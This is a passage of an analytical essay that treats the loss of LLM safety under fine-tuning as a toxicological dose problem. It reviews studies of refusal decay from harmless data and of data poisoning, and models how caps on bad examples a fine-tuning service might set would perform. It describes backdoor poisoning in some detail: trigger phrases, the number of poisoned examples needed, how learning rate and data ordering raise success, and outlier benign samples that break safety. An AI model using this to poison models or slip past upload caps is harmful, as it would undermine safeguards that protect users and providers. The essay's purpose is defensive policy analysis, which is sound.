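An analyst can measure the dose of harmful training data by counting the harmful examples, but most people who fine-tune a model use none, and their models can still lose refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of about 50,000 everyday instructions with answers. The model's harmful-response rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, on the same 330 prompts and with the same strict scoring as in the harmful-example experiments. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, another general instruction dataset, raised the rate somewhat less in both models.

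None of these runs included harmful examples, so the dose has to be something else. The obvious candidates are the learning rate and the number of steps, which together determine how far training can move the weights.

### Eight runs on the same data

The Llama run used the officially recommended settings, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128. Qi and colleagues also tried smaller batches and a higher learning rate. Each run passed through Alpaca once, so halving the batch size doubled the number of steps. The table gives the harmful-response rates, with approximate step counts for 50,000 examples.

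| Batch size | Steps | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 32 | 1,560 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 16 | 3,120 | 23.6% | 46.4% |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harmful-response rate at every batch size. Taking eight times as many steps raised it by less than 50%. Each result apparently comes from a single run, but the effect of the learning rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If the learning rate made no difference, the four highest results would all fall in the right-hand column only one time in 70.

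Even the mildest run in the grid has an extra risk of 15.5%, so the benchmark dose, the dose that gives a 10% extra risk, lies below the tested settings.

### Haber's rule

Toxicologists face a similar problem with gases, where the dose depends on both the concentration and the length of exposure. Haber's rule, named after the German chemist Fritz Haber, who worked on poison gas in the First World War, combines the two by multiplying them:

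C × t = constant for a given effect

If the rule holds, one hour at ten parts per million does the same harm as ten hours at one part per million. In fine-tuning, the learning rate can stand in for the concentration C and the number of steps for the time t. This is plausible because their product roughly measures the total distance the weights move.

The Alpaca grid contradicts the rule. If the default run, with the lower learning rate and 390 steps, counts as one unit of C × t, the run with the higher learning rate and the same number of steps has a dose of 2.5, and the run with the lower learning rate and 3,120 steps has a dose of 8. The larger dose should have done more harm, but its harmful-response rate was 23.6%, compared with 34.2% for the smaller dose. This test and the curve below are new calculations.

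Haber's rule fails for many gases too, and toxicologists often use a modified version, Cⁿ × t = constant. When n is above 1, concentration matters more than time. For the grid to fit, the higher learning rate has to outweigh eight times as many steps:

2.5ⁿ > 8, so n > ln 8 / ln 2.5 = 2.3

That is only a minimum, but fitting a log-logistic curve to all eight runs gives an estimate of n itself. On the best-fitting curve, the odds of a harmful response (the harmful share divided by the rest) are proportional to C^1.03 × t^0.26, which makes n about 4. The curve comes within four percentage points of every result. It implies that either lowering the learning rate by about a third, to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or cutting the number of steps to about a sixth would reduce the default run's extra risk to 10%. Both settings are outside the tested range, so these estimates are extrapolations.

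The estimate of n is also imprecise. If one of the eight results, the 23.6%, were five points higher, the estimate would fall from 4.0 to 3.1. Five points is the median gap between seeds in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, where the largest gap was 26 points.

More seriously, the grid varies the number of steps only by varying the batch size. A gradient from 16 examples is a noisier estimate of the full-dataset gradient than one from 128, so the runs with more steps also had noisier steps. Noise makes successive steps partly cancel out. Qi and colleagues used the optimiser AdamW, which keeps the typical step size close to the learning rate. Under AdamW, pure noise would make the distance from the starting weights grow with the square root of the number of steps, which alone would give n = 2. A clean test would hold the batch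 size fixed and compare several learning rates at several step counts.

### Why damage might grow with the fourth power of time

It is not obvious why harmless data should weaken refusals. Training can move a model's billions of weights in billions of directions, and refusals seem to depend on relatively few of them. If 1,000 directions out of 7 billion mattered, a random movement would have only about one seven-millionth of its squared length in them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, which contains the fourth-power bound mentioned earlier, attributes the damage to the curvature of the path that training takes.

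The paper measures damage as the fall in the model's average log-probability of the desired answers, such as refusals. It assumes that the model starts out optimal by this measure, so the slope is zero at the start, as at the top of a hill. Small movements therefore cause damage proportional to the square of the distance moved.

The bound depends on three further conditions. Damage must be concentrated in a small set of sensitive directions. The first fine-tuning gradient must be almost perpendicular to them, which is why a check at the start of training would find little wrong. And the gradient must turn towards the sensitive directions as the weights move, because the landscape that training descends is curved. The paper calls the strength of this turning γ. It acts like a constant acceleration, so the movement s into the sensitive directions grows like the distance a falling stone covers:

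s ≥ γt²/2 − εt − (terms of order t³)

Here ε is the small overlap that exists at the start, and s is weighted by how strongly each direction affects the model's answers. Damage is about s²/2. Keeping only the leading term gives:

damage ≥ γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the time therefore multiplies the bound by 16. With harmful examples, the first gradient probably already points partly into the sensitive directions. If so, s grows in proportion to t and damage grows with the square of s, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by four.

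The fourth-power result is a lower bound, so it is awkward to use for setting limits. Halving the training time divides the bound by 16, but the actual damage may fall by much less. The bound is also uninformative at the very start of training, because the term εt exceeds γt²/2 until t reaches 2ε/γ. The theorem on damage allows an error of the order of the cube of the total distance moved. That distance grows roughly in proportion to t at first, so the error could initially exceed the fourth-power term.

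A log-probability also measures something different from a harmful-response rate. Qi and colleagues set their models to always choose the most probable next word, so the probability of a refusal can fall for some time before another opening overtakes it and the reply to a given prompt changes. Damage that grows smoothly could therefore look like a threshold in the harmful-response rate.

The Alpaca grid can test one prediction of this result. The derivation treats training as a continuous flow, in which t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Any law in t depends only on that product, so it implies Haber's original rule, with n = 1, but the grid results fit only n above 2.3. This mismatch is a reason not to apply the fourth power to runs of several hundred steps, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which covers only early training and leaves out gradient noise.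 The paper's experiments can't test this prediction because they compare datasets after training and don't track damage over time.

An upper bound would be more useful to someone setting a limit. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive one for fine-tuning that keeps the weights within a distance r of the original model:

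safety gap after training ≤ L × r + safety gap before training

The safety gap is again based on log-probabilities, and L is the steepest rate at which it can change within that distance. A service that knew L could divide the loss of safety it would tolerate by L and cap the distance at the result. L is hard to measure for a model with billions of weights, because it depends on the worst direction anywhere in the permitted region. Chen and colleagues also used Orca, a general instruction dataset, as the alignment data in their experiments, so their "safety" gap measured how well the model kept its general instruction-following rather than its refusals.

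### Fifty steps may do most of the damage

The November 2026 experiments in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* include tests partway through fine-tuning, which the Alpaca grid lacks. The researchers fine-tuned eight models with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using three seeds for each combination. Every run took 200 steps with batches of eight, at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The harmful-response rate here is the share of 288 AdvBench and HarmBench requests that a judge model labelled as complied with. The tests partway through covered one seed of each combination, 40 runs in all.

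In 22 of these runs, the harmful-response rate ended at least ten percentage points above its starting value. The median rise in this group was 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200. Under a fourth-power law, doubling the steps from 25 to 50 would have multiplied the rise by 16 instead of 2, taking it to an impossible 144 points. Any fourth-power stage must therefore have ended within roughly the first 25 steps.

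The learning rate rose briefly and then declined for the rest of the run, so late steps changed the weights less than early ones. This explains only part of the levelling off after 50 steps. Measuring dose as the sum of the learning rates at each step corrects for the decline. By a new calculation from the published schedule, the models had received 45% of their total dose after 50 steps, but about 82% of the final damage had already occurred.

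A straight line between the first two checkpoints puts a ten-point rise at about 28 steps, or some 220 examples. This resembles a benchmark dose, but it would be a mistake to use it as one. The 22 runs form a group only because of how they ended, and the median rise in the other 18 was zero at every checkpoint. (Whether a user could avoid the damage by stopping early is a question for the experiments on insecure code.)

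### More examples, no more harm

Other experiments suggest that the curve can be flat over a much wider range, and perhaps turn down. Qi and colleagues found that training on Alpaca for more epochs did not necessarily increase the harmful-response rate. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training on 100 Alpaca examples with training on 5,000, for five epochs each. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in its original form and in two versions with extra safety training. GPT-4o mini judged the replies to Qi and colleagues' 330 prompts. The results are averages over two seeds.

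| Starting model | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, original | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

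With full fine-tuning, the larger dataset did less harm in five of the six comparisons, but the average fall in the rate was only about four points. That is too small to distinguish from no change, given how much results can vary between seeds. The safest reading is that the harm from full fine-tuning had already reached its plateau by 100 examples, or 25 steps. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection against full fine-tuning, even though both specially trained versions of each model began with a rate of zero.

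The results at the higher dose may also be unreliable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, the original Llama model's score fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000. A model this impaired may fail to answer harmful questions because it has lost the ability to answer questions in general. Qi and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their flat results. This would justify dropping the higher dose, as toxicologists sometimes do when early deaths interfere with the effect under study. The experimenter should set the rule in advance, for example by excluding any dose at which general ability falls below a stated level.

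LoRA gave a more ordinary dose–response relationship. The larger dataset did more harm in all six comparisons, while the original Llama model still scored 65% on MMLU. Measured against that model's harmful-response rate of 6.2% before fine-tuning, the extra risk was below zero at 100 examples and 41% at 5,000, so the benchmark dose lies between those sizes. For the original Qwen model, the extra risk at 5,000 examples was only 2%. LoRA is a better starting point for fitting a curve to harmless data, because full fine-tuning at these settings produces no intermediate effects.

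Harm peaks more clearly when the examples are selected rather than sampled at random. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, ranked harmless examples by how unusual they were to the model and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the most unusual ones. Harm peaked at around 50 to 100 examples and then gradually declined. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness of the replies was 1.18 before training, 1.13 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, 1.38 after the whole dataset, and 3.47 after 100 selected examples.

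Each increase in the number of examples reached further down the ranking, so the average potency of the examples fell as their number rose. The decline therefore doesn't mean that more examples of the same potency do less harm. Guan and colleagues offer much the same explanation. A service that checks only the size of an upload can misjudge the risk, because 100 harmless-looking examples can do more damage than 50,000.

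### The same settings with different data

Even among ordinary datasets, the content can matter more than the training settings. The next table shows harmful-response rates, averaged over three seeds, for two of the models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Code-Alpaca consists of programming instructions, GSM8K of school mathematics problems and MedQA of medical exam questions. All runs used 200 steps and a batch size of eight.

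| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B, full | Qwen3-8B, LoRA | Qwen3-8B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.7% | 3% | 3% |
| Alpaca | 47% | 79% | 26% | 47% |
| Dolly | 45% | 69% | 28% | 47% |
| Code-Alpaca | 39% | 79% | 28% | 62% |
| GSM8K | 0.3% | not tested | 3% | not tested |
| MedQA | 1% | not tested | 3% | not tested |

The two exam-style datasets had almost no effect on these models. This was the usual pattern across the eight models, but OLMo-2-13B's harmful-response rate rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K, so a service can't assume that mathematics problems are safe. The table also shows that a learning rate is hard to interpret without knowing the training method. Full fine-tuning used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the LoRA rate, and still did considerably more damage.

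If neither the settings nor the type of data gives a reliable measure of dose, it may help to measure what training has changed inside the model. Toxicologists distinguish the dose an animal receives from the amount that reaches the affected organ, and they use biomarkers, such as a change in the blood, that appear before the animal is visibly ill. The researchers' main experiment suggests a possible biomarker for refusals. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probe unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions.

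At the last word of the request, the probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last piece of text before the model's answer, the gap the probe measured between the two kinds of request (relative to the spread of its readings) shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The weakened versions still contained detectable information about whether a request was harmful, but this information led to a refusal less reliably.

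The reading before the answer tracks the damage fairly well. Within each model, the correlation between the remaining gap and the rise in the harmful-response rate was between −0.69 and −0.93. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the reading had almost reached its final value after 25 steps, while the harmful-response rate had made less than half of its eventual rise. But the reading's scale differs between models. Qwen3-32B kept 57% to 76% of its gap in runs where the harmful-response rate rose by 11 to 20 points, while Gemma-3-12B kept 42% to 50% in five runs where the rate rose by at most 8 points. A service would have to calibrate the measure separately for each model.

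Some of the damage is easy to reverse, which fits the idea that the underlying information remains in the model. Guo and colleagues brought the harmful-response rate back to zero with 10 safety examples after training on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 harmless ones. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate without retraining, from 60% to 2% in one Llama model and from 86% to 35% in another.

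### Gentler settings

The Alpaca grid suggests that users should lower the learning rate before they shorten the training, though this may reduce performance. In *DataRx* (2026), which compares two learning rates for task-specific fine-tuning, the higher one generally gave better task accuracy. Even at the lower rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the models tested, lost a substantial part of its safety behaviour. The learning rate also affects how well other precautions work. In *AsFT* (2025), two defences that rely on added training data kept harm low only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harm rose quickly outside it. A method that restricted the direction in which the weights could move worked over a wider range.

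LoRA looks like the most effective choice in Guo and colleagues' results, at least for small datasets. They also tried ASAM, a training method that favours regions where small changes to the weights have little effect. With 100 examples, ASAM cut the original Qwen model's harmful-response rate from 64% to 33%. With 5,000 examples, the rate was 60%, slightly higher than with ordinary training. A precaution that delays the damage shifts the dose–response curve to the right, so it can look very effective in an experiment that tests only one small dose.

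The training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, may matter in a similar way. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on the same data and tested the models with prompts designed to get around refusals. On the mathematics dataset GSM8K, the objectives gave similar results at training budgets of 25,000 to 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and diverged at 200,000 to 400,000, where ordinary fine-tuning left models the most vulnerable. ORPO, which also trains the model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, had the lowest attack success rate at the largest budgets, but models trained with it learned the mathematics less well. Averaged over all budgets, an objective that penalises departures from the original model had a higher attack success rate on GSM8K (11.5%) than ordinary fine-tuning (8.5%), although Vennemeyer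 and colleagues describe it as limiting vulnerability.

Adding safety examples to the training data only partly preserves safety behaviour. After fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, GPT-3.5 had a harmful-response rate of 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues mixed in 250 safety examples, the rate was 21.8%. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Another approach gives each training example its own potency. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes how the weights drift cumulatively towards unsafe directions during harmless fine-tuning, and scores each example by how far its update points in those directions. Regulators treat mixtures of dioxins similarly, multiplying the amount of each compound by its relative potency and adding up the results. A fine-tuning service could add up the scores of the examples in an uploaded file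 and treat the total as the dose. This assumes that the examples' effects are additive, but the harmful-response rate, at least, does not keep rising in proportion to the total, since it plateaus after 100 examples in full fine-tuning.

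## Poisoned examples: does their number or their share matter?

Because the content of the training data matters so much, a fine-tuning service might prefer to limit bad examples directly, by capping either their number or their share of an upload. A 1% cap would allow ten bad examples in a file of 1,000 and a thousand in a file of 100,000, while a cap on their number would be the same for both files. The better choice depends on whether clean data dilutes the effect of bad data, and two large experiments suggest opposite answers.

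### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who slip bad examples into someone else's training data. These examples install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase the attacker chose.

Their largest experiment tested pretraining, the main training that comes before any fine-tuning. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers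 measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50.

At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of more than 20 while the effect stayed about the same.

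The figure of 250 applies to this attack, not to backdoors in general. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They used 2,500 poisoned documents, then gave the model ordinary further training. In a single run, the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries worked.

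### Backdoors in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a service faces. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless three Latin-sounding words followed them. Each poisoned example contained a harmful question, the trigger and a harmful answer. For each one, they added a harmful question without the trigger, answered by a refusal, and filled the rest of the file with harmless instructions. The files ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Training lasted one epoch, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00005. GPT-4o then judged whether the model complied. They ran each combination five times and highlighted the median.

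The share of harmful questions that the models answered when the trigger was present depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. A hundredfold increase in file size made little difference. Without the trigger, the models kept refusing. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, answered 96% of harmful questions with the trigger and none without it, so an ordinary test of refusals would not have detected the problem.

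Souly and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, although GPT-3.5 needed more of them than Llama did. In another version, the trigger made the model answer in German. At file sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports similarly that two Llama models needed about 50 poisoned examples, in files of 1,000 to 10,000, to learn to comply after a trigger.

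For the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula in which β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the file:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

They didn't calculate benchmark doses, but these can be worked out from the formula. With a background close to zero, the BMD10 is 7.7 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000 and 11.1 in a file of 100,000. A hundred times as much data raises the benchmark dose by only 3.4 examples, and the increase is the same at any other level of response. Expressed as a share, the BMD10 falls from 0.77% to 0.011%, a factor of about 70. For this attack, a fixed limit across file sizes would work far better as a number of poisoned examples than as a share.

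The exact values are less trustworthy than the comparison. A computer search selected the formula from many simple expressions, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could lead to a different formula.

### Why clean data barely diluted the poison

The design of the experiments suggests an explanation. Training lasted one epoch, so the model saw each poisoned example once, however long the file was. The harmless instructions never contained the trigger, so they didn't train the model to refuse questions that did.

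Training directly against the backdoor works, even in small amounts. After installing the German backdoor in GPT-3.5, the researchers trained the model to answer German questions in English, and 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean training afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate in Llama close to zero. The number of poisoned examples predicted the success rate well only when they were scattered through the file.

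A higher learning rate reduces the number of poisoned examples needed, because each one moves the weights further. In files of 1,000 examples, raising OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20.

Packing the poison into fewer batches made each poisoned text less effective. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters, using batches of 1,024 texts. The model needed more poisoned texts in total when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Each batch produces only one training step, and the average gradient from 500 similar texts points in nearly the same direction as the average from 100, so the extra texts add little. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. If they are right,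 the number of steps that include poison may be a better unit of dose than the number of examples, at least when poison is dense.

### Image generators: the share matters

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, reached the opposite conclusion about text-to-image models. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven datasets and had each version produce 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. A safety classifier, LlavaGuard, labelled both the training images and the generated images.

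| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Two of these datasets contain the same 96,000 unsafe images. Where they made up 1.2% of the data, 20.6% of the outputs were unsafe, compared with 26.2% where they made up 9.6%. The rate of unsafe outputs rose by three percentage points when the researchers cut the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 1,200 but kept their share at 1.2%. They attribute the rise to the lack of variety in such a small dataset.

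Even with every labelled unsafe image removed, 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues attribute part of this rate to the text encoder, a separately trained component that converts the prompt into numbers. Replacing it with a version trained for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%. The classifier may also have missed some unsafe training images. On harmless prompts, only about 1% of outputs were unsafe, whatever the training data.

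The background is less precise than the figure of 16.6% suggests. Over five training seeds, the average rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% with no unsafe images, and from 21.6% to 22.0% with 1.2%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the effect of the unsafe images looks real. (In the published grid of these repeats, the first row and the first column contain the same five numbers for both datasets. This is probably a copying error, so the true spread is uncertain.)

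Friedrich and colleagues fitted a Hill curve that levels off at about 27% unsafe outputs. A new calculation from their curve puts the BMD10 at a poisoned share of 3.7%, where an extra risk of 10% corresponds to 24.9% unsafe outputs. A straight line between the results at the neighbouring tested shares, 1.2% and 5%, gives 4.6%. Both estimates are within the tested range, unlike most benchmark doses for harmful text examples.

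### Does the trigger explain the conflict?

Souly and colleagues studied behaviour tied to a trigger, while the image study measured a general tendency. This difference could matter a great deal. If bad and clean examples give different answers to the same kind of prompt, training produces a compromise that should depend on their proportions. A trigger removes the conflict, because the model can learn one answer for prompts with the trigger and another for prompts without it.

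Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the quantity that training minimises as:

total loss = (1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × poisoned loss

Here ε is the poisoned share. The expression doesn't include the number of poisoned examples, so only the share would matter if training reached the expression's minimum. In their pretraining runs with text models, untriggered corruption worsened performance on clean text roughly in proportion to a power of the share. But they compared models trained on the same amount of text, so a higher share always meant a higher count.

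Earlier results collected in *Homeopathic Learning* give this explanation mixed support. In one experiment without a trigger, a model picked up a preference from another model's outputs, and the effect nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a model without the preference. The explanation predicts this strong dilution. But Rando and Tramèr found in 2023 that a backdoor planted in human preference data failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned, even though the backdoor had a trigger.

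The difference between text and images is a less convincing explanation. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned text models without a trigger on 50, 100 or 200 examples, with harmful shares from 0% to 100%. They scored how closely the change in each model's weights resembled the change produced by purely harmful training. The share alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in this score, depending on the model, while the count alone explained 61% to 76%. The score is a ratio, which may favour the share, and it doesn't measure behaviour directly.

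In an image model, too, the effect of poisoned examples did not follow their share of the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* describes a small classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 500 digits that carried a white patch and the false label 7. The classifier labelled 9.8% of patched test digits other than 7 as 7. When the researchers lowered the poisoned share by adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled digits, the figure rose to 60.5%.

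### Counting every time the model sees an example

Repeated passes over the data may explain more. Friedrich and colleagues trained every model for 100,000 steps with batches of 256, so each model processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats, whatever its dataset size. The model with 7.94 million training images therefore trained on each one about three times, while a model with one million trained on each about 26 times.

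Of the two models trained with the same 96,000 unsafe images, one processed unsafe images about 310,000 times in total and the other about 2.5 million times. The three datasets with a 1.2% share all gave about 310,000 exposures. Because the number of steps was fixed, total exposure depended on the share and therefore explains the image results just as well. Bao and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, since every run took 100 steps. In Souly and colleagues' one-epoch runs, the number of exposures equals the number of poisoned examples. Measuring the dose in total exposures would therefore remove much of the apparent conflict.

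The number of poisoned examples may not be the right unit, because a repeated example probably teaches less than a new one. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes models that received extra pretraining on safety-related text before fine-tuning. Their rate of harmful compliance on AdvBench was 7.9% after one pass through the safety text and 7.2% after repeated passes that more than doubled the amount processed, compared with 11.8% for models given ordinary web text instead. Repetition added little, although these examples were protective rather than harmful.

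The digit classifier is a more direct counterexample. All its training runs took the same number of steps, so when clean digits were added, the model trained on poisoned ones less often, by a factor of about 4.6 if the batches were random samples. The backdoor still spread to more digits.

To test whether number or share matters, a researcher could fine-tune a text model for one epoch on 50 harmful examples without a trigger, mixed into datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples in total, and then measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. If the rate of harmful responses stayed constant as the dataset grew, that would suggest the number matters, while a falling rate would point to the share. Training on the smallest dataset for several epochs would show how much repeated exposure adds. Until someone runs this experiment, the backdoor result is weak evidence about the general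 loss of refusals.

### The same 50 examples under two rules

Suppose two customers each upload 50 bad examples, one in a file of 1,000 examples and the other in a file of 100,000. The service trains for one epoch with a batch size of 32. It can cap bad examples at 1% of the file or at ten per file, which is the number the 1% cap would allow in the smaller file. The last three rows of the table are new calculations.

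| | 50 in 1,000 | 50 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad examples | 5% | 0.05% |
| Share cap of 1% | Rejected | Accepted |
| Count cap of 10 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Steps with at least one bad example | About 25 of 32 | About 50 of 3,125 |
| Success rate of a backdoor, by the Llama formula | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| Added unsafe outputs, by the image curve | 8.9 points | 0.3 points |

If the poisoned examples carry a trigger, the share cap accepts an attack that works about as well as the one it rejects. Spreading those examples through a longer file also doubles the number of training steps that include them. If the examples affect general behaviour and the image curve applies, the count cap rejects a large file that would do almost no harm. A customer with 100,000 legitimate examples could easily include ten bad ones by accident. Applying the image curve to text fine-tuning is only an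 illustration, and 0.05% is far below the lowest non-zero share tested.

The count cap would accept a file of exactly ten harmful examples and nothing else, which was enough to raise GPT-3.5's harmful-response rate to 89% in 2023. The share cap would reject that file because all of its examples are harmful. To stop both attacks, a service would have to apply both caps and multiply the count by the number of epochs, since GPT-3.5 was trained on those ten examples five times.

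## Six models at five doses: variation between models and uncertainty factors

A cap on bad examples in fine-tuning data has to be based on experiments with particular models, and other models may be more sensitive. Toxicologists use uncertainty factors to allow for such differences, but choosing these factors for fine-tuning requires knowing roughly how much models differ at the same dose.

The most useful evidence comes from *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, an October 2026 study of whether freezing some of a model's layers (its successive stages of computation) protects its refusals. The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with three seeds for each combination of model and dose, for a total of 90 runs.

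### Where refusal broke

Every run used LoRA for three epochs, with batches of four and a learning rate of 0.0002, so training on five examples took at most six steps. The researchers then gave each model 40 AdvBench requests and counted coherent replies that contained a preset refusal phrase. They considered refusal broken if the model refused at most 20% of the requests. Before training, the six models refused between 91% and 100%. The table shows how many of the three runs at each dose broke refusal.

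| Model | 5 examples | 10 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All models | 7 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Five examples were enough for Llama and Yi, but ten were not enough for Tulu or OLMo-2-7B. Tulu and Llama share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training, which can therefore at least double the number of examples needed.

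The result for OLMo-2-13B is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate set of runs on this model, neither five nor ten examples broke its refusals, although ten had done so in all three runs of the sweep. Ten examples may be close to the number needed to break this model's refusals, so that small differences between runs decide the outcome.

These breaking doses are much higher than benchmark doses. A fall to 20% refusal is an extra risk of about 80%, counting every failure to refuse as harm, whereas the usual benchmark response is 10%. By a new calculation, the dose for 80% extra risk on a log-logistic curve with slope parameter b is 36^(1/b) times the dose for 10% (the BMD10), or 6 times if b is 2 and 2.4 times if b is 4. Tulu broke between 10 and 25 examples, so its BMD10 would be about 2 to 4 examples on the shallower curve and 4 to 10 on the steeper one. Llama's would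 be at most 0.8 and 2 examples, respectively.

### The runs that kept refusing

The study mainly aimed to find the layer at which copying the original model's internal state into the damaged model restores refusal. Refusal can only be restored where it has been lost, so the researchers left out the 18 runs in which the model still refused more than 20% of the requests. They also left out nine runs on a seventh model, Mistral-7B, which refused only 16% to 18% of the requests before any harmful training.

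These exclusions suit the study's purpose, but they would make an estimate of variation between models too low. In the remaining 72 runs, refusal broke every time at five examples, but Tulu, Qwen and OLMo-2-7B are missing from that dose. Leaving out Mistral removes the other extreme, a model with hardly any refusals to lose.

If a run kept refusing, its breaking point must lie above the tested dose. Statisticians call such data censored and have standard ways to use them. We can model the variation in breaking doses between models with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If each model's breaking dose lies between the lowest dose that broke most of its runs and the next dose down, the best fit has a median of about seven examples and a standard deviation of 0.65 in natural logarithms. Under this fit, roughly two-thirds of models would break within a factor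 of 1.9 of the median.

On this fit, which is a new calculation, dividing the median dose by 2.9 gives a dose below the breaking dose of 95% of models. Because the sample has only six models, an analyst who wants 95% confidence of covering 95% of models would have to divide by more than ten, even if the six breaking doses were known exactly. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the six models come from only four families.

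### Where the factor of 100 comes from

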